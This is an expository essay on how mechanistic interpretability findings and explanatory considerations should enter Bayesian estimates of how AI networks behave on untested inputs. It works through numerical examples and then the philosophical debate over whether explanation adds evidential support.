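# Mechanistic Explanation as Evidence in Bayesian Estimates of AI System Behaviour

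## Bayes' theorem, mechanisms and two kinds of evidence about AI

A mechanistic explanation of an AI system's behaviour describes the internal parts and steps that produce it. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through automated training on large amounts of data. Nobody writes the steps down in advance, so researchers have to work them out, and often they have not. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems still need to estimate how they will behave in untested situations. A Bayesian estimate expresses the answer as a probability and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it when evidence arrives. How much a mechanistic explanation should change that probability, if at all, depends partly on an old dispute about explanation in the philosophy of science and partly on what researchers can currently learn about a network's internals.

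### Odds and likelihoods

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in a claim thinks it three times as likely to be false as true. The credence in a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence is its prior, and the credence afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two. For rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is

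P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where the upright bar means "given". P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if A is true. Dividing it by the likelihood on B gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the theorem with mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one of them died is 0.87%. Suppose we learn that this person was 75 or older. That age group made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The odds of death rise from roughly 1:114 to 1:11, or a probability of 8.2%. Death remains unlikely despite this strong evidence because the prior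 was so low. The likelihood (57%) is much higher than the posterior (8.2%), and people often confuse the two.

Evidence enters the calculation only through likelihood ratios, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states. If two hypotheses predict a result equally well, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds between them, however impressive it looks. Everything else has to go into the priors. The same entry lists some respectable grounds for a prior: the simplicity of a hypothesis, whether it is ad hoc, and whether it has a reasonable causal mechanism. On this view, a mechanism can affect a hypothesis's probability before any new evidence arrives. Other Bayesians treat a prior simply as one person's degree of belief, but the arithmetic is the same.

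### Mechanisms and depth

Philosophers of science have proposed many definitions of a mechanism since the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a minimal definition has found broad acceptance: a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. One of the entry's examples is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth re-emits the energy as infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. A correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature would not, by itself, describe any of these steps. One can also picture a mechanism as the chain of items between an input and an output, which suits a neural network well.

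A mechanism is the mechanism of a particular phenomenon, so "the mechanism of the network" means little until one has picked a behaviour. Mechanisms also nest inside one another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the search for a single true way of dividing a network into parts, and argue that the right level of description depends on the researcher's purpose. For forecasting, the useful level is presumably the one that distinguishes networks that will behave well on new inputs from those that will not.

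Some explanations are deeper than others. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start from the idea that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A formula relating a plant's height to the total water and fertiliser it receives is explanatory because changing the water changes the height by about the predicted amount. But the formula fails if the gardener pours all the water on the last day of the growing season. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still hold in that case, and is deeper because it holds across a wider range of conditions. Their other main example is Galileo's law of free fall, which relates the height of a drop to the time it takes. It fails for drops from very great heights or on Mars. Newton's laws cover both cases because they include the planet's mass and radius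 as variables, while Galileo's law treats them as fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

They also describe a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives correct answers at a few chosen heights and wrong ones everywhere in between. They refuse to call it an explanation, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. A network that has learned to be right only on the inputs in its test set would be much like this doctored law.

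Mechanistic depth depends on how far an explanation goes into the parts and steps behind a behaviour and how many changed conditions it covers. A deeper explanation can be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, a shallow rule of thumb often fits its own narrow domain better than the deeper theory does. Their account of depth applies to explanations that are already true, or nearly true, of the system. Depth alone is no reason to think an explanation is true, and the added detail may even make it less likely to be true.

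### Evidence from outputs and evidence from inside

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that training adjusts. When an input arrives, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a result to the next layer. These results are called activations, and unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a probe can show that the information is present but not that the network relies on it. To learn that, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the network's internals and observe how its output changes. They may switch off a component (ablation), copy in activations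 from another run (patching) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information.

Behavioural evidence comes from a system's outputs on chosen inputs. Internal evidence comes from its weights or activations, and includes the effects of altering them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a behavioural level, a representational level (what information the activations encode) and a mechanistic level (whether that information is causally used). Probes belong to the representational level and interventions to the mechanistic one. None of these borders is sharp. Williams and colleagues point out that the result of an intervention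 is itself a change in behaviour, and that researchers often come to suspect a particular mechanism by carefully studying where a system breaks down. Evidence is internal if getting it requires access to the inside of the network.

Behavioural evidence has two weaknesses for forecasting. First, a system can be right for the wrong reasons, as Millière and Buckner put it, by exploiting a regularity that happens to accompany correct answers in the test. Second, exhaustive testing is often infeasible because the space of possible inputs is too large, as Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. There will therefore be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the data on which the system was trained or tested. Their main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It classified an apple with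 a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. They write that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this error, but that it was easy to explain and predict once researchers had found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This one favourable case does not establish how often knowledge of a network's insides leads to a correct prediction.

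### Two rules that pass the same tests

Suppose an evaluator knows that a network has learned either rule A, which is general, or rule B, a shortcut that gives the same outputs as A on every input in the test set. The evaluator initially considers the two equally likely, and the network then passes every test.

Both rules made that outcome certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. A thousand more tests of the same kind would not help. On new inputs, however, the rules come apart: the network will fail 2% of the time if it follows A and 60% of the time if it follows B. The expected failure rate is

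0.02 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.31

or 31%. A network that follows either rule will not actually fail at anything like that rate. The figure is an average over what the evaluator does not know.

Now researchers look inside. Say they switch off a component that rule B would need, and the network's outputs do not change. Suppose this result has probability 0.8 if the network follows A and 0.2 if it follows B, since the method is imperfect. The likelihood ratio is 4, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, and the credence in A rises to 80%. The expected failure rate becomes

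0.02 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.136

| State of the evidence | Credence in A | Credence in B | Expected failure on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| All tests passed | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| Internal finding favours A | 80% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Internal finding favours B instead | 20% | 80% | 48.4% |

The general formula behind these sums is

P(behaviour) = sum over all candidate mechanisms of P(behaviour | mechanism) × P(mechanism)

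and it follows directly from the rules of probability. In the example the failure rates under each rule stayed at 2% and 60% throughout. All that changed was the weight on each. This assumes that the finding has no bearing on failure once the rule is known or, in the usual term, that the rule screens off the finding from the failure. A real finding might also give some information about how badly rule B fails, in which case both factors would change.

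An internal finding is therefore useful for a forecast only if it is more probable under some mechanisms than under others, and those mechanisms differ in the behaviour being forecast. If rule B also failed only 2% of the time, the evaluator would still learn something about the network from the same experiment, but the forecast would not change.

The two results in the table are equally probable before the experiment, so the expected estimate afterwards is the average of 13.6% and 48.4%, which is 31%, the same as the estimate before it. An evaluator cannot reasonably expect an internal study to lower the estimate on average, because if one possible result would lower it, another must raise it.

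Behavioural evidence can be just as informative as the internal finding if it comes from the right inputs. Suppose the evaluator can test the system on a few of the new inputs. A single pass has probability 0.98 under A and 0.40 under B, a likelihood ratio of 2.45. Two independent passes have a ratio of about 6, which raises the probability of A to 86% and cuts expected failure to about 10%, slightly better than the result from the internal finding. A single failure would reduce the probability of A to about 3%. The case for looking inside is therefore strongest when the evaluator cannot test the inputs that matter, because they are rare or dangerous to try, or because nobody has thought of them.

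This happens in real networks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 270 small networks that learned to classify strings of parentheses from ambiguous training data. One rule that fits the data accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Another accepts only strings whose parentheses nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, but the training data contained no such strings to distinguish the two. All the networks scored perfectly on familiar data, but on unfamiliar strings they fell into clusters that followed one rule or the other to varying degrees.

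Unlike in practice, the evaluator in this example knows the full list of rules. *Inductive Logic* warns that evidence can only compare the hypotheses someone has thought of, and that an unconsidered one may do better than any of them. Suppose there is a rule C with a prior of 10%, leaving 45% each for A and B. Rule C also passes every test, but it fails on 90% of new inputs and gives the reassuring internal result as often as A does. After that result, the expected failure rate is about 25%, nearly double the 13.6% that an evaluator who hadn't considered C would report.

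### Three separate questions

A further question is whether the quality of an explanation is itself evidence. Suppose no one has looked inside the network, but a colleague offers an elegant account of why it would have learned rule A. A defender of inference to the best explanation, the practice of favouring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals, might say that this elegance should raise the credence in A. But the colleague has made no new observation, and both rules predicted the test results perfectly. If the account deserves any weight, it belongs in the prior under the Bayesian scheme described so far, and the evaluator must not count it again when the results come in. Philosophers disagree about whether explanation can contribute anything more.

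A finding about a mechanism can be evidence in the same way as any other observation. In the standard Bayesian account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is evidence for a hypothesis if and only if it raises the hypothesis's probability, which happens exactly when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The finding about rule B's component met that condition, and would have done so even if rule A were an unsatisfying explanation. The main disagreement is about how much weight to give such findings relative to behavioural ones. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that mechanistic findings matter more for language models than for people, because we understand people's ways of thinking better in advance.

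Whether current tools produce findings good enough to use is an empirical question that the arithmetic can't settle. The example assumed the values 0.8 and 0.2, whereas in medicine such numbers come from trying a test on patients whose condition is already known. If the reassuring result turned up in half of all networks that follow rule B, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6 instead of 4, and expected failure would fall only to about 24%. It is therefore consistent to hold that mechanistic findings are evidence in principle and that those available today should hardly change anyone's estimate.

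The evidence so far gives some support to that cautious position. *Agentic Large Language Models* considers mechanistic evidence the strongest kind for claims about machine cognition, but finds it scarce. For every capability it reviews, most of the evidence is behavioural, and mechanistic evidence is mostly absent for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks on their own. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that fully understanding a model might make it possible to predict its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, but concedes that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge.

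Mechanistic methods can also find too many explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) repeats an experiment 100 times on varying training data and counts the circuits (parts of a network that could account for its behaviour) and their possible interpretations. When the search starts from circuits, the fitted line implies roughly 230 circuits and 190,000 interpretations at a training-data entropy of one bit (entropy measures how evenly the data is spread over the possible cases). When the search starts from candidate algorithms, between two and three algorithms remain on average. A method that returns as many accounts of one network as the search from circuits does could easily return an A-like account of a network that follows rule B. The more easily it does so, the closer its likelihood ratio comes to 1.

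## The formal dispute over whether explaining adds support

Defenders of inference to the best explanation think that a colleague's elegant account of why a network would have learned rule A may deserve some credit, but they disagree about where to include that credit in a Bayesian calculation. Much of the current debate goes back to the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. He argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that it is irrational to update by Bayes' theorem and then add a bonus for explanatory quality, because a bookmaker can sell people who do this a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

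### The price of a bonus

According to Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, van Fraassen criticises a policy of giving hypotheses that explain well extra credibility, beyond what they get from updating by Bayes' theorem (conditionalisation).

The earlier example of the two rules can show what goes wrong. There, an internal study was as likely to favour A as B, and a result favouring A raised the credence in A to 80%. Suppose the evaluator also finds A the more satisfying explanation of such a result and always adds ten points for that, ending at 90%. A bookmaker who knows this offers three bets:

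- Before the study, the bookmaker pays the evaluator $80 for a ticket that obliges the evaluator to pay out $100 if the network follows A. If the study favours B, the sale is void and the $80 goes back.
- Also before the study, the evaluator bets $5 at even odds that the study will favour A.
- If the study favours A, the evaluator buys a ticket from the bookmaker for $90 that pays $100 if the network follows A.

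By the evaluator's own credences, each bet is fair at the moment of making it.

| Bet | Study favours A, A is true | Study favours A, A is false | Study favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a ticket for $80 | −$20 | +$80 | $0 |
| Betting $5 on the study | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Buying a ticket for $90 | +$10 | −$90 | no sale |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The bookmaker needs to know only the evaluator's policy, and nothing about the network. The evaluator loses money because they put two prices on the same ticket in the same circumstances, $80 in advance and $90 on the day.

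The same scheme would exploit a bonus for anything, such as the length of the network's name. It would fail against an evaluator who had included the ten points in the prior or the likelihoods from the start. With a likelihood ratio of 4, an evaluator whose prior in rule A is about 69% reaches 90% by ordinary conditionalisation. With a likelihood ratio of 9, an evaluator with an even prior also reaches 90%. Either set of numbers might be unreasonable, but neither exposes the evaluator to a Dutch book. Van Fraassen's argument therefore rules out a bonus added after conditionalisation, but leaves open whether explanatory quality may influence the prior or the likelihoods.

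Igor Douven, among others, has defended bonus rules against van Fraassen's betting argument, and one may also doubt that the prospect of losing money has much to do with what it is rational to believe. In *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, Climenhaga (2017) claims to have a separate proof, which doesn't depend on betting over time, that such rules make a person's credences inconsistent at a single time. But he also thinks van Fraassen chose an uncharitable version of inference to the best explanation.

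### Putting explanation inside the theorem

Philosophers called compatibilists think that inference to the best explanation can be reconciled with Bayesianism. Samir Okasha (2000) proposed that a better explanation has a higher prior, makes the evidence more probable, or both. On his account, someone who favours the better explanation is just applying Bayes' theorem.

Lange shows that this is too strong as a general rule. Suppose Jones has an infection. One hypothesis is that he touched infected matter, with a prior of 1% and a likelihood of 20%. Another is that his blood contains antibodies to the infection, with a prior of 10% and a likelihood of 40%. Touching infected matter would explain the infection, whereas the antibodies result from it and don't explain it. Yet the explanatory hypothesis has both the lower prior and the lower likelihood.

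The rule also fails when restricted to hypotheses that would each explain the evidence. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so the two look nearly the same size in the sky. A common cause would explain this match better than coincidence would, but astronomers have good reason to believe it is a coincidence. Lange therefore gives the compatibilists the weaker claim that explanatory quality contributes something to the prior or the likelihood, though other considerations may outweigh it.

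Peter Lipton, who wrote the best-known defence of inference to the best explanation, distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true, from the likeliest. He thought that people often use loveliness to estimate probabilities that they cannot judge directly. In an example that Lange quotes, thinking through how a mechanism might link a cause to an effect gives us some idea of how probable the effect would be with the cause and how improbable it would be without it. Similarly, an evaluator might not know how often a network that follows rule B would pass a certain internal check, but could estimate this likelihood by working through how a network might carry out the rule. The estimate can then be used in Bayes's theorem like any other likelihood.

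Finn Dellsén (2018) gives explanation a more modest role. According to Lange's summary, Dellsén holds that comparing hypotheses as explanations helps us identify the most probable one under consideration, which we should then investigate further, but doesn't establish how probable it is. This would help a researcher choose which of several candidate mechanisms to test next, but would be much less useful to someone who has to quantify the risk of failure.

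Leah Henderson (2014) argues that a Bayesian need not consider explanatory quality, because a preference for the better explanation emerges from priors and likelihoods set on other grounds. One of her examples is retrograde motion, in which a planet that usually drifts in one direction against the stars appears to turn back for a while. In Copernicus's model, with the Sun at the centre, this has to happen whenever one planet overtakes another. In Ptolemy's model, with the Earth at the centre, each planet moves on a small circle called an epicycle, whose own centre travels around the Earth, and the planet appears to turn back only if the circles have the right sizes and speeds. Because other sizes and speeds would produce different motions, Ptolemy's model has to spread its probability over all of them. It therefore gives less probability to the motion we see, and that motion favours the Copernican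 model without any added weight for explanatory quality.

Others think explanatory quality should limit which priors are rational. Jonathan Weisberg (2009) pointed out that if any prior is allowed, someone can be confident that one hypothesis explains the evidence better and still consider its rival more probable, without breaking any rule of probability. Requiring better explanations to have higher priors would prevent this. But this requirement is hard to justify, and the two critics who attack it most directly think that explaining adds no support of its own at any point in the calculation.

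### The screening-off thesis

Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation and EXPL the claim that H would explain O if both were true. Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, hold that

P(H | O & EXPL) = P(H | O)

or, in words, that the observation screens off explanatoriness from the hypothesis. Once we know O and have worked out how probable it makes H, learning that H would explain O should change nothing.

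Roche and Sober's main example is about smoking and lung cancer, and they give it numbers in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* (2017). Suppose we examine a large random sample of people over 50. In the sample, 30% were heavy smokers before age 50, but among those who got lung cancer after 50, 70% were. We then hear of Joe, who is over 50 and was not in the sample. Our credence that he was a heavy smoker before 50 should be near 30%, and should rise to near 70% when we learn that he got lung cancer after 50. Next we learn that if Joe was a heavy smoker, that would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think our credence clearly should not change. The 70% came from counting smokers among cancer patients, and the count is the same whatever explains the cancers.

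The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not have explained his cancer, but it would have been just as reasonable to infer the smoking from the cancer. Roche and Sober add that Fisher's hypothesis is not equivalent to the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. Persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cancer cases if smoking causes cancer, but should make no difference if a gene causes both.

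An evaluator who has observed an AI system's failure rates on a random sample of the inputs it will receive doesn't need an explanation, like someone estimating Joe's smoking. But if the inputs will change, or someone is about to alter the system, the evaluator has to predict the effect of that change, and rival causal hypotheses imply different effects.

Roche and Sober use the same reasoning against explanatory priors. A prior is often the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanatoriness could not affect that posterior, it cannot affect the prior. The remaining case is a prior based on no observations. The hypothesis that Joe smoked heavily explains a good deal if he gets lung cancer and very little if he doesn't. Before we know whether he does, we have no more reason to raise the hypothesis's prior for the first possibility than to lower it for the second. The argument seems strong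 against credit for explaining one particular fact. It has less force against priors that reward general features such as simplicity, though Sober has argued elsewhere that legitimate appeals to simplicity also rest on empirical assumptions.

The thesis does not depend on having a sample, either. Roche and Sober imagine that Jack and Jill are either full siblings or father and daughter, and that Jack has one copy of a rare gene. By the rules of genetics, Jill has a 50% chance of having one copy in both cases. If we then learn that Jack's having the gene would explain Jill's having it, we can infer that he is her father, but the probability that she has it is still 50%.

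### When the association might be a fluke

Climenhaga argues that the thesis fails in the smoking case itself. Smoking and cancer could be connected in three ways: smoking sometimes causes cancer, cancer sometimes causes smoking, or they sometimes have a common cause. If none of these is true, the association in the data is a huge fluke, and we should not expect it to continue. Joe's cancer then would not change the probability that he smoked. Since it does raise that probability, it must do so because we believe in some connection. Climenhaga concludes that the observation supports the hypothesis only to the extent that we have evidence of an explanatory connection between them.

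A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the probability that Joe smoked, given his cancer, is 70% if there is some connection and 30% if there is none, and that the data have left us 95% sure of a connection. The overall probability is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

so becoming certain of the connection would raise it from 68% to 70%. That breaks the equality, but the gap is small, and it shrinks as the data accumulate because a large enough sample makes a fluke almost incredible. Climenhaga himself accepts that both probabilities approach the observed frequency.

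Roche and Sober reply that an association without an explanatory connection need not be a fluke. Suppose that British bread prices and Venetian sea levels have both risen steadily for 200 years, each for its own reasons. Days with above-average bread prices tend to have above-average sea levels, and new samples of days from the same period will reliably show the same pattern. Climenhaga had anticipated this case. He says bread prices are evidence about sea levels only because they are evidence about the date, so the pattern should disappear once the date is part of our background knowledge. Roche and Sober answer that some counterexamples involve places instead of times. They also object to the step from "there is some connection" to "smoking causes cancer". If smoking never caused cancer, smoking and cancer might still have a common cause, and the association would not be a fluke.

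Climenhaga's further argument against the original thesis concerns Joe's case, not smoking in general. To complete it, he supposes that only smoking could give Joe cancer. Roche and Sober seem right to reply that anyone in Joe's position who has cancer must then have smoked, so the probability that Joe smoked, given his cancer, is 100% with or without EXPL, and the equality holds.

On the more general question, the two sides partly describe different inferences. For Roche and Sober, Joe is a random member of the population that the sample came from, so the estimated frequency in that population applies to him. Climenhaga extrapolates from past cases to a new one, which requires some reason to expect the pattern to persist. An evaluator whose system will soon receive new kinds of input is closer to Climenhaga's case.

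### Resilience and the x-spheres

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston (2014) accepted the equality for cases with plenty of frequency data, but thought that explanation could still have another evidential role in those cases. In their example, as Roche and Sober report it in *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), an urn holds 1,000 imaginary x-spheres. Sally and Tom watch someone draw ten at random, five blue and five red, and put them back. Each then has a credence of 50% that the next one will be blue. But Sally also knows that x-spheres explode if anyone stores blue and red ones in unequal numbers, so she has an explanation of the even split. Ten more draws then all come up blue. Sally's credence stays at 50%, while Tom's rises a lot, to about 73% if he began by treating every proportion of blue as equally likely. McCain and Poston describe Sally's credence as more resilient, because the explanation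 changed how she should respond to later evidence without raising her credence.

Roche and Sober answer that, given Sally's knowledge about explosions, it makes no further difference that she also has an explanation. They add that McCain and Poston have changed the subject, because the thesis concerns whether H gains support from the fact that H would explain O, while Sally's explanation bears on a different hypothesis, about the next sphere. In Joe's case, learning that his smoking would explain his cancer would not make our credence any more resilient, because it would not affect how we should respond to new data about other smokers.

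According to a course handout on McCain and Poston's *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, their rejoinder is that if explaining something means citing its causes, Sally's knowledge of the causal facts is her explanation, so Roche and Sober cannot credit the knowledge but not the explanation. This seems right for causal explanations, but it makes the dispute largely verbal. Both sides agree that Sally should discount the run of blue spheres because of what she knows about how x-spheres behave. That knowledge is a finding about a mechanism, and nobody in the debate denies that it can be evidence.

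Resilience is also only as well justified as the claim behind it. Suppose that after the first ten draws Sally has a 1% credence that the story about explosions is false and that 90% of the spheres are blue. Ten blue draws in a row are over 350 times as probable on that hypothesis as on an even split. Her credence in it should rise to about 78%, and her credence that the next sphere is blue to about 81%, which is higher than Tom's. Sally can ignore the ten blue spheres only if she is almost certain of the mechanism. An evaluator who explains away a run of failures because a network "is known" to follow rule A must be almost certain of that too.

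McCain and Poston also offered cases without frequency data. In one, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a long-standing oddity in Mercury's orbit, and they thought that discovering this made the theory more probable. Roche and Sober reply that the support came from the theory's logical implications for the orbit, so adding that the theory explains the orbit would count the same thing twice. Their reply assumes logical omniscience, meaning that people already see every logical consequence of their beliefs. They allow that an explanation might help anyone else notice a consequence they had missed. McCain and Poston agree about the double counting, but hold that the explanation already contributed to the support counted the first time.

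### How far the thesis reaches

In 2017, Marc Lange contributed an example about a jewel robbery to the debate. The police find a single blond hair in the safe, and one of several suspects, Jones, has blond hair. Lange argued that the case against Jones grows stronger if we learn that his being the robber would explain the hair, because this removes a doubt about whether the robber left it. In *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge* (2019), Roche and Sober object that this rules out a possibility in which Jones committed the robbery and the hair came from someone else. Ruling out a possibility in which Jones is guilty would ordinarily make his guilt less probable. They concede that his guilt could become more probable if enough possibilities in which he is innocent were also ruled out. For instance, learning that a card is neither a spade nor the ace of diamonds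 raises the probability that it is a diamond from 13 in 52 to 12 in 38. But Lange had not shown that the robbery case works this way.

In the same paper they limit the thesis to "many realistic cases" in which the background information includes suitable frequency data. They regret having written in 2013 that explanatoriness "cannot" give a hypothesis a boost, and they allow that it may do so in other realistic cases, even some that involve frequency data. The title of their first paper suggests a much stronger claim. Anyone who cites the thesis against a mechanistic explanation has to show that the case at hand is one the thesis covers.

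Even this narrower thesis is a problem for the idea that one should believe the best available explanation. Suppose a patient has pleuritis (inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus would explain both symptoms. So would flu together with the rare condition Bloom's disease, since flu can cause pleuritis and Bloom's disease can cause the rash. In Roche and Sober's invented figures, lupus has a frequency of 0.5% overall and 9% among people with both symptoms, and the combination of flu and Bloom's disease has the same frequencies. Lupus is the more unified explanation because it needs only one cause. But a doctor who knows only the symptoms and these frequencies should give each diagnosis a credence of 9%.

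The obvious reply is to limit inference to the best explanation to cases without relevant frequency data. Roche and Sober call this ad hoc unless someone gives an independent reason for it. For forecasting, there seems to be a practical reason, since people with good frequency data on the behaviour they care about have little need to rank explanations.

### Lange on surrogates for explanation

Lange disagrees with the compatibilists as well as with Roche and Sober. He thinks compatibilists usually get the right posterior but miss the reason for it. On their account, the prior and the likelihood stand in for explanatory quality, which has no significance of its own. He argues from the fact that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are always brightest, and therefore nearest, when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. In the Copernican model this follows from the geometry, whatever the speeds of the planets,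 but in the Ptolemaic model it happens only if each of these planets goes round its epicycle at exactly the rate the Sun goes round the Earth.

The Ptolemaic hypothesis can either leave the speeds open or specify the speeds that produce the match. Suppose the Copernican model and the open Ptolemaic one each have a prior of 50%, and one in a thousand of the possible combinations of speeds would give the right result. The observation then has a probability of 1 on the Copernican model and 0.001 on the open Ptolemaic one, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the Copernican model. If we write the speeds into the Ptolemaic hypothesis, its likelihood rises to 1 but its prior falls to 0.05%, and the odds are again 1,000 to 1.

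Lange objects that both versions of the hypothesis have the same explanatory defect, a suspicious coincidence of speeds, yet the compatibilist has to record it as a low likelihood in one and a low prior in the other. He thinks an account of scientific reasoning should treat like cases alike. The objection has some force as a point about how to describe the reasons of astronomers such as Kepler. But the two calculations give the same odds, so someone who wants only the probability can write the hypothesis either way.

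Lange's own proposal changes the probabilities more. He suggests that a hypothesis gains support when it would provide the kind of explanation that we have come to expect from similar cases. Suppose a doctor is 40% confident that a cluster of upset stomachs has a single shared cause, and 50% confident that, if it does, the cause was a particular soup. The soup hypothesis then has a probability of 20%. The doctor learns that tainted food caused a similar outbreak in another town, and becomes 60% confident of a shared cause here. Provided that the other outbreak has no other bearing on the soup, the soup hypothesis rises to 30%. This is ordinary conditionalisation, with no bonus added for explaining, but the hypothesis gains support because it would explain the illnesses by a single shared cause.

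On this view, no feature makes every explanation better. Simplicity may count for a hypothesis in physics but against one in anthropology, where simple accounts often oversimplify. Francis Crick warned that simplicity can mislead in biology too, because natural selection builds on whatever is already there. If Lange is right, the elegance of the colleague's account of rule A supports it only to the extent that researchers have found elegant rules inside comparable networks. If they have found clumsy rules instead, its elegance should count against it.

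Roche and Sober reply that, with suitable background beliefs, any fact can become relevant to any hypothesis. For instance, we might already know that if EXPL is true, Joe belongs to a subgroup with an especially high rate of smoking. Learning EXPL would then raise our credence that he smoked, but so would learning any other fact we knew to be tied to the subgroup in the same way. They conclude that "there is nothing special about explanatoriness".

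Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, replies that the background beliefs can themselves be about explanations. His example is Joseph Priestley's inference in 1767 that the electrical force, like gravity, probably weakens with the square of the distance. Benjamin Franklin had found that a charged hollow conductor exerts no electrical force on a charged body inside it. Similarly, a uniform shell of matter exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, because gravity follows the inverse-square law. Franklin's result alone supported that law for electricity, since the law entails it. But Lange thinks the explanation of the gravitational case added further support, and could do so only because people expected two such similar facts to have similar explanations. They could not have based this expectation on an observed frequency, because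 they had no sample of forces.

Lange accepts Roche and Sober's equality in Joe's case, but argues that explanation matters earlier, in deciding whether to apply the sample to Joe. If Joe were an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, the frequency of smoking among human cancer patients would be no guide to his habits, because the causes of his smoking or not smoking would be quite different. Roche and Sober could reply that their example requires Joe to be a random member of the sampled population, which an extraterrestrial is not. But judging whether a new case belongs with the old ones presumably requires some opinion about what causes the behaviour in each. An evaluator makes this kind of judgement whenever they use a test score to estimate performance in use.

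Lange goes further and argues that nobody could make observations without some beliefs about explanations, because reporting that you see a red apple partly means saying that the apple explains your report. He admits that this depends on contested views about perception and offers it as one possible account.

### Informative hypotheses and probable ones

Writers on inference to the best explanation usually judge explanations by a list of virtues. Lipton's list includes mechanism, precision, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with background beliefs. Cabrera (2017), in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, points out that compatibilism works only if each virtue on the list makes a hypothesis more probable. He asks of each one whether, other things being equal, a hypothesis that has it will have a higher posterior than a rival that lacks it. By Bayes' theorem, this means asking whether

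P(H1) × P(E | H1) > P(H2) × P(E | H2)

where H1 has the virtue, H2 lacks it and E is the evidence. For some virtues, he argues, the answer is no. These are informational virtues, which make a hypothesis say more about the world without making it more likely to be true.

The clearest cases are those in which one hypothesis entails the other. As Roche and Sober put Cabrera's point, a theory that entails another can never be more probable than it on any evidence, even if it has wider scope. "This network will fail on unfamiliar inputs because it follows rule B" may be a better explanation of some early errors than "this network will fail on unfamiliar inputs", but it cannot be more probable. This argument does not apply to genuine rivals, which exclude one another. A detailed hypothesis can easily be more probable than a vague one that is incompatible with it, and Cabrera's challenge is to show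 that the detail makes it more probable.

He also considers the proposal that explanatory virtues should constrain rational priors, but doubts that anyone can defend such constraints in general. He instead proposes treating inference to the best explanation as a guide to which hypotheses deserve commitment as research programmes. A detailed hypothesis about a network's mechanism may be worth pursuing because it gives researchers more to test, even when they think it is probably false. It is a mistake to report enthusiasm for pursuing a hypothesis as the probability that it is true.

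### Disputes about the number and disputes about finding it

Some of these disagreements would lead two people with the same evidence to different probabilities. Van Fraassen's evaluator ends at 80% or 90% depending on whether there is a bonus. Climenhaga disagrees with Roche and Sober over whether learning of an explanatory connection should change a credence already based on frequencies, though the difference is slight in a large sample. The proposals to constrain priors, Cabrera's challenge to them, and Lange's view that known explanations of similar cases can support a new one would also affect the probabilities people reach. Resilience concerns the probabilities a person should have after further evidence.

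Lipton and Dellsén mostly discuss how people find or compare probabilities they do not already know. The argument over Mercury's orbit addresses the same problem insofar as it concerns people who have not yet worked out what a theory implies. Lange's complaint about surrogates leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 and concerns which feature of the hypothesis should get credit for them, not how people find or compare probabilities.

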